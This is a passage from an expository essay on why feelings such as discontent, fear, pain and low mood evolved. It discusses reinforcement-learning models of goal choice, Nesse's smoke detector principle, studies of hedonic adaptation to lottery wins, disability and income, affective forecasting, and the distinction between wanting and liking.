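Here E means the average over what might happen. Let *V* be the discounted reward the agent would really receive on average from its present state, and *V̂*(*s*) its estimate of this for any state *s*. At each step *t*, the error is

δ*ₜ* = *rₜ* + γ*V̂*(*sₜ*₊₁) − *V̂*(*sₜ*)

The first two errors, with their discounts, add up to

*r*₀ + γ*V̂*(*s*₁) − *V̂*(*s*₀) + γ*r*₁ + γ²*V̂*(*s*₂) − γ*V̂*(*s*₁)

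The two terms in *V̂*(*s*₁) cancel, and each later estimate cancels in the same way. What remains is the sum of discounted rewards, whose average is *V*, minus the estimate at the start:

*U* = *V* − *V̂*

This requires that the estimates stay bounded, so that discounting shrinks the last one to nothing, and that they stay fixed while the agent adds up the errors. For a fixed goal, *V̂* at the start is a constant, so the agent still pursues the goal as efficiently as it can. But if the agent already knows a goal's value exactly, the expected prediction error is zero.

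Gershman also considers a mixture of the two measures, α*V* + (1 − α)*U*, which equals *V* − (1 − α)*V̂*. The table shows both for some goals the forager might choose, with α = ¼.

| Goal | *V* | *V̂* | *U* | Mixture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Figs in a familiar grove | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Fish in a pool she has barely tried | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| The same fish once she fishes well | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 |
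| Honey on a cliff she can't climb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By either measure, she first goes fishing and ignores the honey. Once she has learned to fish, expected prediction error gives her no reason to choose any of these goals, but under the mixture she goes back to the figs. Gershman argues that an agent can't easily cheat the mixture. If it made everything rewarding, it would soon expect the rewards and its positive errors would stop. If it learned more slowly to keep the errors coming, it would lose value.

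He connects the theory to several findings about people. For example, when experimenters asked young children to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach. When asked to make a game of it, they tended to jump for a higher one. This fits the idea that people choose goals they can learn from, although children may also simply enjoy jumping.

Other evidence fits the theory only with extra assumptions. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid genetic tests, which Gershman explains by noting that they tend to underestimate their risk, so a test would probably bring bad news. Pigeons choose an option that gives advance information but half as much food, and he suggests that they do so because they underestimate its value. Without an independent measure of what a person or pigeon expects, the theory can accommodate both avoiding and seeking information.

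The theory also leaves open how an agent could know *V* − *V̂* in advance. If the forager knew that fishing was worth 0.4 more than her estimate, she could correct the estimate without going to the pool. She would instead need a rougher clue, such as her recent progress at similar tasks. Gershman says that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and that its predictions of people's goals still need to be tested.

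### What the simulations say about evolution

Simulations by Dubey and colleagues show that discontent can help a simple learner, but they don't show that natural selection favoured it for this reason. The researchers searched a small set of reward functions chosen in advance and supplied the aspiration levels themselves. Selection had to work with the mutations that arose and the brains that animals already had. The forager's ancestors may also have had other ways to keep exploring, such as curiosity or high initial hopes.

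A more capable learner may not benefit from an aspiration. In the test with ten clearly different options, a standard algorithm that learns from the task reward alone, and adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried, earned 4,876, against 4,796 for the best agent with an aspiration. It had no such advantage after the payoffs suddenly changed, because its designers had not built it for changing conditions. Dubey and colleagues suggest that, whatever an agent's constraints, selection could have favoured comparisons for their effect on learning. But their agents have strong constraints, since they learn by trial and error without a world-model and explore mostly at random.

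The agents also have no neighbours to compare themselves with. An aspiration level could come from watching others, but in these simulations the designer sets it, so the results explain little about why the forager envies a fuller basket. Dubey and colleagues leave social comparison for future work and warn against generalising from their simulations to real situations.

Better evidence would come from cases where the learning account and the measurement account make different predictions. If dissatisfaction mainly promotes exploration, it should weaken when a person knows there is nothing better to find. If it mainly helps her distinguish between similar options, it should persist when she knows them all well, as long as she still has to choose.

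## Why fear, pain and low mood are so common

Discontent after a success can push the forager towards better trees, but fear, pain and low mood are harder to explain because they often seem to achieve nothing. Bergstrom and Meacham (2016), in *Depression and anxiety*, report that more than 20% of Americans have an anxiety disorder in a given year, and nearly 10% have a mood disorder. These disorders usually begin before or during the childbearing years, when selection against harmful traits should be strong. Estimates vary. Bergstrom and Meacham put the lifetime rate of anxiety disorders in the United States at 30%, while *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* gives a common worldwide estimate of about 15%.

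### The smoke detector principle

Suppose the forager hears a rustle in the grass that could be a leopard or a bird. Running away costs her 100 calories whether or not a leopard is there. If she stays and it is a leopard, the attack costs her the equivalent of 10,000 calories. Let *p* be the probability of a leopard. If running protects her completely, staying costs her *p* × 10,000 on average, so she should run when

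*p* × 10,000 > 100, or *p* > 1/100.

Nesse (2018) uses these figures in *The smoke detector principle* to illustrate a general rule that an animal should respond whenever the probability of danger is greater than the loss from responding divided by the loss that responding prevents. If running only halved the harm, it would save 5,000 calories, and the threshold would rise to 1 in 50. The principle is named after household smoke detectors, whose false alarms people put up with because missing a fire would be far worse.

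Nesse's conclusion that 99% of the forager's flights will be false alarms holds only for sounds exactly at the threshold. She also runs from louder sounds, which are much more likely to be leopards, so the overall share is lower. Nesse calculates this share for several cases in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), assuming that the loudness of harmless and dangerous sounds follows two overlapping bell curves with averages two standard deviations apart. If an attack does ten times as much harm as running, and the two kinds of sound are equally common, a little over a third of all flights are false alarms. If an attack does a thousand times as much harm and only one sound in ten is dangerous, 89% are. Even if the averages were four standard deviations apart, the figure would still be 65%.

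Nesse found no data on how real signals of danger overlap with harmless ones, and he admits that the harm from failing to flee is hard to estimate. The principle therefore explains why a healthy alarm system can produce many false alarms, but it doesn't predict how many. People can usually take drugs for pain, fever, nausea or anxiety without coming to harm, which is some indirect evidence that many of these responses are unnecessary when they occur. But the body has several overlapping defences, so blocking one may do little harm even if it was useful. Occasionally the harm is serious, as when drugs suppress a patient's cough after surgery and pneumonia follows.

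### Fear where danger is common

The rule implies that the forager should run more readily in a valley with many leopards, because a rustle there is more likely to be a leopard. *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic* makes the same prediction about human anxiety. However, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) show in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* that this prediction can fail when an animal faces the same choice repeatedly.

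In their model, an animal uses one unit of energy at each step and gains two if it forages. It dies if its reserves run out or if it forages while a predator is present, and it reproduces once it has ten units. When the chance of a predator at each step rises from 5% to 20%, the best strategy is to wait for a stronger sign of danger before fleeing, because an animal that flees gets hungrier and has to forage later among the same predators.

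The usual prediction holds if fleeing doesn't drain the animal's reserves, or if the danger will soon pass. If animals can also die from causes they can't control, such as disease, a moderate number of predators should make them warier, and a large number should make them bolder again. Trimmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which cichlid fish that had lived with high risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues. Likewise, a forager in a fairly safe valley might be jumpier than one living among many leopards, even if both are healthy.

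### How fear and pain get stuck

Experience also changes how easily an alarm goes off. After a leopard attack, the forager has good reason to flee the same spot more readily. Nesse thinks panic disorder may develop when the same adjustment follows a false alarm. Someone who panics in a shop reacts as if the danger had been real, so the next panic attack comes more easily. Some people then stay at home for weeks and never learn that the shop is safe.

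Pain can escalate in a similar way. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, suggest that repeated pain makes the body more sensitive because it indicates that earlier protection was inadequate. This sensitivity makes further pain more likely, which could help explain chronic pain. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* (2025) notes that many species can adjust their sensitivity to pain. This suggests that the adjustment has a function, although it can produce harmful pain.

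*Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety* attributes some harmful anxiety to bad luck, which can have lasting effects even on a good learner. Suppose one trip in ten to a grove goes badly, which is a risk worth taking, and foragers give up on the grove if their first two trips both go badly. One forager in a hundred will then avoid a good grove for life, because by staying away she never learns that most trips go well.

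Too little fear is dangerous as well. The same article cites evidence that people who are unusually free of anxiety die earlier, on average, than people with moderate anxiety, partly because they have more fatal accidents in early adulthood. They may differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that anxiety would have protected them. In *Fear and Fitness*, Marks and Nesse (1994) suggested that too little fear might be a disorder. Doctors would rarely see it, because people who feel no fear don't ask for treatment.

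Some fears are much easier to learn than others. Nesse, in *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective* (2022), describes experiments by the psychologist Susan Mineka and her colleagues on young monkeys raised in a laboratory. At first, the monkeys happily reached over a toy snake to get banana. After watching one video of another monkey reacting fearfully to a snake, they developed a lasting fear of snakes. A similar video with a flower had no comparable effect. Nesse thinks people now fear harmless snakes too much, and guns, fast driving and electrical wires too little.

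Some panic attacks happen without any outside threat. One theory is that they are false alarms from a system that monitors the body for signs of suffocation. In 2026, *Beyond fear circuits* compared a map of altered brain activity in panic disorder with a map of how much each region had expanded during evolution. The altered activity was more concentrated in regions that had expanded less. This fits an old alarm system, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.26), and the location of the activity doesn't show what the system evolved to detect.

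### Low mood and failing efforts

While fear can help the forager avoid a loss, low mood often follows a loss or repeated failure. In *What Good Is Feeling Bad?*, Nesse (1991) proposes that mood regulates how much effort people invest. Most people are somewhat too optimistic, which keeps them going through short bad periods. If the forager gave up on a fishing pool after one empty day, she would never learn to fish there. But if she catches nothing for months, continued optimism wastes her time. On Nesse's account, low mood then reduces her effort and makes her reconsider what she is doing.

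Giving up a goal is hardest when people have already invested a lot in it and have no good alternative. Nesse and Schulkin think this is why many people keep pursuing goals they can't reach while their depression gets worse. They don't conclude that severe depression is useful. Nesse (1999), in *The Evolution of Hope and Despair*, calls it a disease and compares the capacity for ordinary sadness to the capacity for pain.

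The same essay also predicts that when effort brings little now, mood should be lower if effort will bring more later than if no improvement is coming. A forager who expects the figs to ripen next week loses little by resting today, while one who expects no figs at all has to gather whatever she can find. If mood simply fell as prospects worsened, the forager who expects no figs would feel worse.

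The behavioural scientists Daniel Nettle and Melissa Bateson define moods as lasting changes in how readily an individual responds to possible good or bad events. *Opposite Effects of Early-Life Competition and Developmental Telomere Attrition on Cognitive Biases*, a study of young starlings, uses this definition and suggests that moods combine information about recent surroundings and the animal's own condition. After a hard season, for example, a weakened forager might run at fainter signs of a leopard but need stronger signs of figs before setting out.

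*Mood as Representation of Momentum* proposes instead that mood tracks whether rewards are rising or falling. If a forager finds fewer figs than she expected in three trees, a lower mood could make her expect less from the trees she hasn't visited, because they have probably had the same weather. If the three bad trees were a coincidence, she would be too pessimistic.

Infection can also cause low mood, which may help because resting leaves more energy for the immune response. Nesse and Schulkin report that up to a third of patients who receive interferon, an immune signaling protein, develop severe depression. This is good evidence that low mood is linked to the immune system, but the symptoms can include suicidal thoughts, which are hard to explain as a way to save energy.

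Another theory, proposed by the psychiatrist John Price in the 1960s, is that low mood helps an animal accept a lower rank without a dangerous fight. Michael McGuire and Michael Raleigh later ran a related experiment on vervet monkeys. Dominant males in this species have high blood levels of serotonin, a chemical messenger that many antidepressants increase. McGuire and Raleigh removed the dominant male from each of twelve groups and gave one of the two remaining males a drug that raises serotonin. The treated male became dominant in all twelve groups. If both males had been equally likely to win, this would have happened about once in 4,000 experiments.

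The result shows that the drug affected rank, but it doesn't show that low mood evolved to make losers submit. Nesse suggested treating a low-ranking male while the dominant male was still in the group. He expected the treated monkey to make a foolish challenge and lose, which would be better evidence that low mood normally protects subordinates.

The symptoms of low mood also seem to depend on its cause. Nesse's work with Matthew Keller, which he summarises in Emotion Researcher, found that people tend to cry and want support after losing a relationship, but to feel guilty, pessimistic and tired after a failure. This fits the idea that low mood adjusts to the problem, though Nesse says more study is needed to tell whether the differences are an adaptation. Not everyone who takes an evolutionary view thinks low mood is useful. The psychologist Nico Frijda, for instance, wrote that sadness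 has no function.

### Why pain hurts

Nesse argues that a sprained ankle hurts because knowing about the damage might not be enough to make the forager stop on her way to the figs. Her hunger and the smell of the figs push her on, and pain gives the injury priority over them. The body can also suppress pain in an emergency. If a leopard chases her, endorphins dull the pain so that she can run on the damaged ankle. This makes sense if the main role of pain is to change what she does.

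An experiment by Antoine Bechara and his colleagues suggests that knowledge doesn't always guide action. People turned over cards from different decks. One deck paid modest, steady amounts, while another paid more per card but had occasional losses that made it worse overall. Healthy people began to favour the better deck before they could say why, and their skin showed signs of arousal before risky choices. Patients with certain kinds of brain damage showed no such arousal, and they didn't use the better strategy even when they knew it. Nesse would have liked a version in which the riskier deck was better, since the patients may simply have been drawn to large rewards.

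People born unable to feel pain accumulate serious injuries and usually die in early adulthood. They miss infections, and their joints wear out partly because no discomfort makes them shift position. Nesse remembers a boy at his school whose mother had to check his whole body every night for wounds. Leprosy can destroy sensation later in life, and some patients don't feel cigarettes burning their fingers down to the bone. These cases show how much people need a working pain system, but not that the signal has to be unpleasant, because these people lack the warning as well as the suffering.

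Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, has lived a long life with very little pain or anxiety. Doctors noticed her condition when she was in her sixties and needed almost no pain relief after hand surgery. In 2019, geneticists reported that she lacks part of FAAH-OUT, a stretch of DNA that affects the neighbouring gene FAAH, and has a common variant that makes FAAH less active. FAAH's enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, and Cameron has unusually high levels of it. She got the lowest possible scores on anxiety and depression questionnaires. But she has often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled burning, and one of her hips was badly damaged before she knew anything was wrong.

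### Pearce's proposal

The philosopher David Pearce accepts that feelings guide behaviour but doubts that any of them need to be bad. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes that people could live on gradients of well-being, in which an injury would feel less good than health but still good. Suppose resting a sprained ankle feels like −2 to the forager and walking on it feels like −8. If everything felt 10 points better, resting would feel like 8 and walking like 2. The difference would still be 6, so she would still rest.

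Daswani and Leike made the same point about adding a constant to an agent's rewards, but it doesn't always hold. If the forager's choices affect how long she lives, the constant matters, because each extra day of life now brings 10 more, which gives her a stronger reason to avoid deadly risks. The constant could also stop a learner from exploring, as a very low aspiration does, unless the learner's expectations rose to match.

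A limited range of feeling, as in Rayo and Becker's model, would be a more serious obstacle. If feelings currently run from −10 to 10 and can't go any higher, fitting them between 0 and 10 halves every difference. Resting the ankle would then be 4 and walking on it would be 1. The forager could still rank the two, but she might confuse options that are closer together. Pearce's proposal therefore works best if a change to the brain could raise the top of the scale as well as the bottom.

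The injuries of people born without pain don't refute Pearce, because these people lack the differences in feeling that his proposal would keep. Cameron's case offers him some support, since she has worked and raised children with almost no anxiety or low mood. But her burns show that she has also lost some of these differences, and she lives in a country with modern medicine. A better test would be a person who never suffers but pulls her hand from a fire and protects a bad hip as reliably as anyone else.

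Nesse proposed a similar test for mood. If low mood stops people from wasting effort, people who can't feel it should persist with hopeless projects and fail to take full advantage of brief opportunities. Cameron nearly fits this description, but a single case can't show whether the prediction is right.

### Doubts about function and design

The smoke detector principle can seem to justify any amount of fear, since a large enough danger would outweigh almost any number of false alarms. To test it, researchers would have to independently measure the harm done by false alarms and by missed dangers. Nesse thinks this is easier for physical defences than for panic. Researchers could, for example, give animals increasing doses of a toxin and record when they vomit. For anxiety, he says, nobody has data on how different levels affected reproduction in ancestral environments, so it is hard to know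 which level would have been best.

He also warns against treating emotions as parts that an engineer designed for separate jobs. Selection formed newer emotions by modifying older responses, so a newer emotion can keep features that don't suit it. Tense muscles help a person run from a predator, for example, but they make a nervous speaker tremble. A researcher who assumes every feature of social anxiety has a purpose would look for a benefit of trembling that may not exist.

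The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the idea that people inherit distinct emotions. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that the brain interprets general sensations, such as unpleasantness or a racing heart, using concepts the person has learned. When the forager's heart races in the dark, she feels fear because she has learned a concept of fear that fits the situation. At a dance, she might experience the same sensation as excitement. Nesse agrees that the search for a distinct brain pattern for each emotion has failed.

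Studies of facial expressions have seemed to support the view that emotions are inherited. The psychologist Paul Ekman found that people in New Guinea who had met few outsiders could recognise emotions in photographs of Western faces, and children born deaf and blind make many of the usual expressions. Barrett replies that many recognition experiments asked people to choose from a short list of emotions, which can make agreement look stronger than it is. This criticism doesn't apply to the evidence from deaf and blind children, although people who make the same expression may not feel the same emotion.

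The smoke detector principle could hold even if Barrett is right. It applies to any response that has a downside and prevents some harm, and an antelope can run from a rustle without a concept of fear. Her view is a greater problem for the claim that selection produced a separate kind of anxiety for each kind of threat, or a separate kind of sadness for each kind of loss. People might learn those distinctions from their language and culture and apply them to a few general feelings that all humans share.

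## How far feelings are a guide to well-being

Many of the forager's fears are false alarms. Her feelings might also mislead her about how well her life is going. The usual argument is that selection shaped feelings to promote fitness, which is different from well-being, so feelings are unreliable guides to well-being.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a feeling such as thirst can serve fitness and still be accurate. To show that a feeling misleads the forager, we need to know how often fitness and well-being conflict in the situations where she has it. Suppose her feelings favour the option that is better for her fitness 90% of the time, and this option is also better for her well-being 80% of the time. If these two kinds of error are independent, her feelings favour what is better for her 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. If fitness and well-being agreed in only half of her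 choices, the figure would be 50%, no better than tossing a coin, even though her feelings would have the same origin.

The argument also applies to beliefs about well-being. People's conviction that friendship is good for them probably has an evolutionary history too, and the philosopher Sharon Street has used the evolutionary origins of such beliefs to argue against the view that values exist independently of what anyone cares about. Someone who distrusts pleasure because it evolved therefore needs a reason to trust the beliefs she uses to judge it.

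How a feeling could mislead someone about her well-being depends on what well-being is. For a hedonist, the forager's enjoyment of a fig is part of her well-being, so it can't mislead her about her well-being at that moment. The sweetness of saccharin is misleading about calories, but the enjoyment is real. The forager can still want things she won't enjoy, and she can be wrong about how she will feel later. A hedonist might also complain that selection left people with less pleasure than they could have had, but that gives no reason to think the pleasure they do have is inaccurate.

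For a desire theorist, feeling satisfied is only evidence that the forager has what she wants. She may want her grown daughter, who has joined another band, to be safe. If the daughter dies and nobody brings the news, the forager stays content although her desire is unfulfilled. For an objective-list theorist, contentment is evidence of goods like health and friendship, but a person can feel content while having a painless tumour or a disloyal friend. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people who live with long deprivation often learn to take pleasure in very little, so their satisfaction hides how much they lack. How strong his argument is depends on how fully people adapt to their circumstances.

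### Lottery wins, disability and lost jobs

The most famous evidence of adaptation comes from a 1978 study by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The accident victims averaged 2.96, so they were clearly less happy than the winners, although popular accounts often say they ended up just as happy.

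The study included so few people that it could easily have missed a real benefit of winning. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, rescaled its result to a gain in happiness of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. The average prize was about $1.18 million in 2011 dollars. If happiness changes in proportion to the prize, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.4 standard deviations to a rise of 0.7 for an average prize.

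Their own study covers 3,362 Swedish lottery players, whom the national statistics office surveyed 5 to 22 years after a draw. In one lottery, they compared each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and birth year who had held the same number of tickets. In two scratch-card games, they compared people who had won prizes of different sizes under the same rules. Within each group, only luck determined who got more money. They published their analysis plan before seeing any answers, and the letter to the players didn't mention lotteries.

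| Measure | Effect of $100,000, in standard deviations | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.012 |
| Overall life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.016 |

An extra $100,000 raised life satisfaction by only about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But spread over 20 years, that money adds $6,000 a year, and people with that much more income are usually more satisfied by about the same amount. The effects on happiness and mental health were about a third of the difference usually seen between people whose incomes differ by that much, and either effect could be zero.

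Lindqvist and colleagues found little sign that the benefit faded. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the effect on life satisfaction was 0.058. Everyone surveyed had won at least five years before, so the survey could have missed an early burst of joy that faded. Early and late winners may also have differed in other ways. Still, the results rule out complete adaptation in life satisfaction.

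Whether the money made the winners better off depends partly on the theory of well-being. The mental health questionnaire, which asks about recent good and bad feelings, comes closest to measuring what a hedonist cares about, and the benefit on that measure was too small to detect. A desire theorist could treat lasting satisfaction with one's finances as evidence that the winners had more of what they wanted. The results are hard to reconcile with Rayo and Becker's model if it is meant to cover people's judgements of their lives, since those judgements did not return to their old level.

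Misfortune can have much larger effects. The psychologist Richard Lucas studied people who became disabled, using two national surveys that question the same people year after year. He followed 679 people in one survey for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 in the other for shorter periods. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. Even the smallest of these falls is more than ten times the estimated effect of $100,000 on life satisfaction.

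The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed one of the same panels with a different statistical method and estimated that people recovered roughly 30% to 50% of the loss. The effect also depends on the type of disability. Poole (2022) found in British survey data from 2009 to 2018 that severity had the biggest influence. He measured it by the number of areas of life in which a person had substantial difficulties. Short but severe disabilities lowered life satisfaction by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first year.

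In an earlier study, *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Lucas and his colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Those who became unemployed were much less satisfied at first and then moved back towards their earlier level, but on average they did not fully return to it, even after finding work. Having been unemployed before didn't reduce the drop in satisfaction from losing another job.

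Some apparent adaptation may only be a change in how people use the scale. A man who once gave a mountain walk 10 out of 10 may, after an accident, give 10 to a day without pain. His ratings could then return to their old level even though he felt worse than before. Such a change would make adaptation look more complete than it is, so it can't easily explain why the ratings in Lucas's studies stayed low.

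Replication Index (2026) objects that adaptation theory also fails to explain lasting happiness, such as that of couples who enjoy 50 years together. Cheerful people may be more likely to marry and stay married, so these couples don't prove that marriage made them happy. But together with the panel studies, they make it hard to believe that everyone returns to a fixed level of happiness whatever happens.

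### Income and happiness

In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily mood stopped improving above a household income of about $75,000 a year, although their evaluations of their lives kept rising. In 2021, the happiness researcher Matthew Killingsworth used a phone app to ask 33,391 working Americans at random moments of the day how they felt, and found no such limit.

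Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the app data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. They concluded in 2023 that mood levels off at an income of around $100,000 only among roughly the least happy fifth of the sample. For most people it keeps rising with income, and among the happiest it rises faster. They think the earlier study missed this because its questions were good at detecting misery but poor at separating contented people from very happy ones. The gains follow the logarithm of income, so moving from $50,000 to $100,000 makes about as much difference as moving from $100,000 to $200,000.

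These are comparisons between richer and poorer people, who differ in many other ways. Two experiments with cash give better evidence of cause, but their results differ. Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn (2022) studied 200 people in seven countries who were each given $10,000. The recipients were happier than a control group over the next six months, and the gains were about three times as large in the poorer countries as in the richer ones. In a larger American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Sarah Miller and her colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments reduced stress only briefly, and that mental health was no better after the first year.

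The American result looks like adaptation, though the recipients also knew the payments would end. It agrees with the Swedish finding that money does little for mental health in the long run. Together, these studies suggest that someone who takes a better-paid job would see a lasting gain in how she judges her life and a smaller, less certain gain in how she feels from day to day.

### Predicting how things will feel

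She also has to predict how she would feel in the job. In one study from *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent academic post. They compared the answers with reports from people who had already been through a tenure decision. The assistant professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for years, but those who had been refused tenure were about as happy as those who had got it.

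Another of their studies compared people in a romantic relationship with people whose relationship had ended. The first group predicted they would be less happy two months after a break-up than the second group actually were. In both studies, the forecasts and the experiences came from different people. If people who get over break-ups easily are also more likely to have them, some of the gap would come from differences between the groups rather than from mistaken predictions.

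Gilbert and colleagues list six possible reasons for such errors. One is that people think only about the event. An academic who imagines losing her job doesn't picture the new project, the school play and the good weather that will also affect her mood. They favour the explanation that people forget how good they are at making the best of things. A man whose fiancée leaves him soon finds reasons why she was never right for him, but he doesn't anticipate finding them, perhaps because rationalising works only when people don't notice they are doing it. This would cause errors only about bad events, whereas the other five could also cause errors about good ones.

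Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that part of the error comes from how researchers ask the questions. Suppose the forager predicts that she would feel 3 out of 10 a month after a fire in the upper grove. A month after the fire happens, a researcher asks how she feels in general. She has been catching plenty of fish, so she answers 6, and the researcher concludes that she overestimated her misery by three points. But she may have thought the first question meant how she would feel about the fire, and she might still answer 3 if asked that now.

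The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the critics' combined analysis of earlier studies had left out many that contradicted their view, miscoded others, and merged experimental conditions meant to have opposite effects. The critics answered in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern of results stayed the same even after they made the exclusions and corrections Wilson and Gilbert had recommended. Lench later led studies of students receiving exam grades and of Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted the intensity of their feelings about the event fairly well, but were worse at predicting how often they would have those feelings and what their general mood would be.

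Both sides accept that people can overestimate how long a feeling will last. People can usually tell whether a feeling will be good or bad, though, and the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) finds no notable errors in those predictions. The forager can therefore rely on her expectation that a quarrel with her sister will hurt. But if she expects the quarrel to make her miserable for a year, she should be more careful about giving up something valuable to avoid it.

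### Wanting without liking

A person can also want something more than she will enjoy it, even when she has had it many times. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades distinguishing wanting from liking in animals. He measures liking by their facial reactions to taste. Rats and mice, like human babies, lick their lips or stick out their tongues when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something bitter. He measures wanting by how hard an animal works for a food and how much of it the animal eats.

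Berridge and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains that respond to reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, even with food in front of them. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, their faces showed the normal signs of pleasure. In another experiment, mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual between their nerve cells ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer pauses than ordinary mice, but showed no more signs of enjoying it. Changing dopamine affected the animals' pursuit of food but not their reactions to its taste. Drugs that act on opioid receptors in a few small areas of the brain can strengthen those reactions.

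Selection could easily separate how much an animal wants something from how much it enjoys it, because selection depends on what animals do. A thirst that got the forager's ancestors to the river helped them survive whether or not the water tasted as good as they expected.

Berridge and Terry Robinson use the distinction to explain addiction. They propose that repeated use of some drugs makes the dopamine system over-responsive to anything associated with the drug, such as a pipe or a street corner. Craving then grows while pleasure stays the same or declines. Because the change can last for years, a person may relapse long after withdrawal symptoms have gone. Some patients with Parkinson's disease show something similar. In a study of about 3,000 patients, 17% of those taking drugs that imitate dopamine had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of the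 others.

The evidence that dopamine has nothing to do with pleasure is weaker. A rat's tongue movements show how it reacts to a taste, but may not show what it feels. In 2019, Laura Ferreri and her colleagues gave 27 people a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it, and a placebo in separate sessions. The participants enjoyed music more on the drug that raises dopamine and less on the one that blocks it. Dopamine might contribute to complex pleasures like music without affecting how pleasant sugar tastes.

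For a hedonist, addiction is a clear case of desire misleading someone about what is good for her. Addiction is harder to explain with a simple desire theory, which implies that each satisfied craving benefits an addict, even if she gets little pleasure from the drug and wishes she didn't want it. This is one reason many desire theorists count only well-informed desires, or those the person endorses when she thinks about them.

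### Veenhoven's case for trusting happiness

The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven agrees that there is no evolutionary reason for people to stay happy, but he draws a different conclusion. In Cato Unbound's *Happiness as a Signal of Good Fit with Human Nature*, he argues that any animal that can choose where to live and what to do needs some way to tell whether it is in the right place, and that feelings provide it. Animals tend to feel good in surroundings that suit their inherited abilities and needs, and bad in surroundings that don't. Humans later evolved the capacity to reason about their lives, but they kept this older system. People judge how happy they are mostly by how they feel, so their answers reflect how well their needs are met.

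On this view, a person can have an unmet need without knowing it, even if her life matches her ideals. If a forager moves to an empty valley because she admires solitude, but is miserable there, her misery is good evidence that she needs company.

The studies of adaptation support Veenhoven's view better than the idea that happiness always returns to a set level. If feelings track needs, a lasting disability should keep making a person unhappy as long as it stops her from doing things she needs to do, while a large prize should do little for the mood of someone who already has enough. The gap between rich and poor countries in the $10,000 experiment also fits his view. Veenhoven has long argued from survey data that people under hardship such as war, poverty and isolation are typically unhappy, and that earlier hardship doesn't make them happier later. If people adapted to everything, those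 under hardship would be about as happy as anyone else.

His argument requires some way to identify needs without looking at happiness. Otherwise, whatever makes people miserable counts as an unmet need, and no evidence could disprove the claim. Food, safety and company are easy to identify as needs because people deprived of them also become ill or die sooner. It is harder to establish how much status or variety a person needs without looking at how happy they are.

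Some feelings also track relative position, which can't improve for everyone at once. The psychologist Norman Feather found that people enjoy the fall of a successful person, especially when they think the success was undeserved. The forager's envy may accurately reflect the fact that her neighbour has more figs. If she feels better when the neighbour's basket spills, her pleasure accurately reflects the change in their relative positions, but neither of them has more to eat. An objective-list theorist would say that her life hasn't improved, whereas a hedonist would have to count the pleasure. Veenhoven accepts that the system has flaws, and a tendency to feel better when others lose out is plausibly one of them.

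### Feelings in modern surroundings

Veenhoven thinks rich modern societies suit human nature well because they provide food and safety better than any earlier society did, and also offer challenge and variety. The psychologist David Buss is less optimistic in *The Evolution of Happiness* (2000). Humans probably evolved in groups of about 50 to 200 people, surrounded by relatives. In a group that small, a forager had a fair chance of being the best at something. Many people now live in small households far from their families, among thousands of strangers, and compare themselves with the most successful and attractive people in the world.

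Tooby and Cosmides, cited by Buss, suggest that people can feel lonely among friendly acquaintances because they have never found out which of them would help in a crisis. Such help is the best evidence of a true friend, since anyone can be pleasant when times are good. But police, doctors and savings now deal with many of the crises in which friends once proved themselves. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, this loneliness is a poor guide to how much support people have.

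His experimental evidence comes mainly from Douglas Kenrick and his colleagues, who found that men felt less committed to their partners after looking at pictures of attractive women, and that women felt the same after seeing descriptions of dominant, high-status men. Part of this evidence is a 1989 experiment in which men who had looked at erotic pictures reported less love for their partners. In 2017, Rhonda Balzarini and her colleagues repeated it in three preregistered studies and didn't find the effect.

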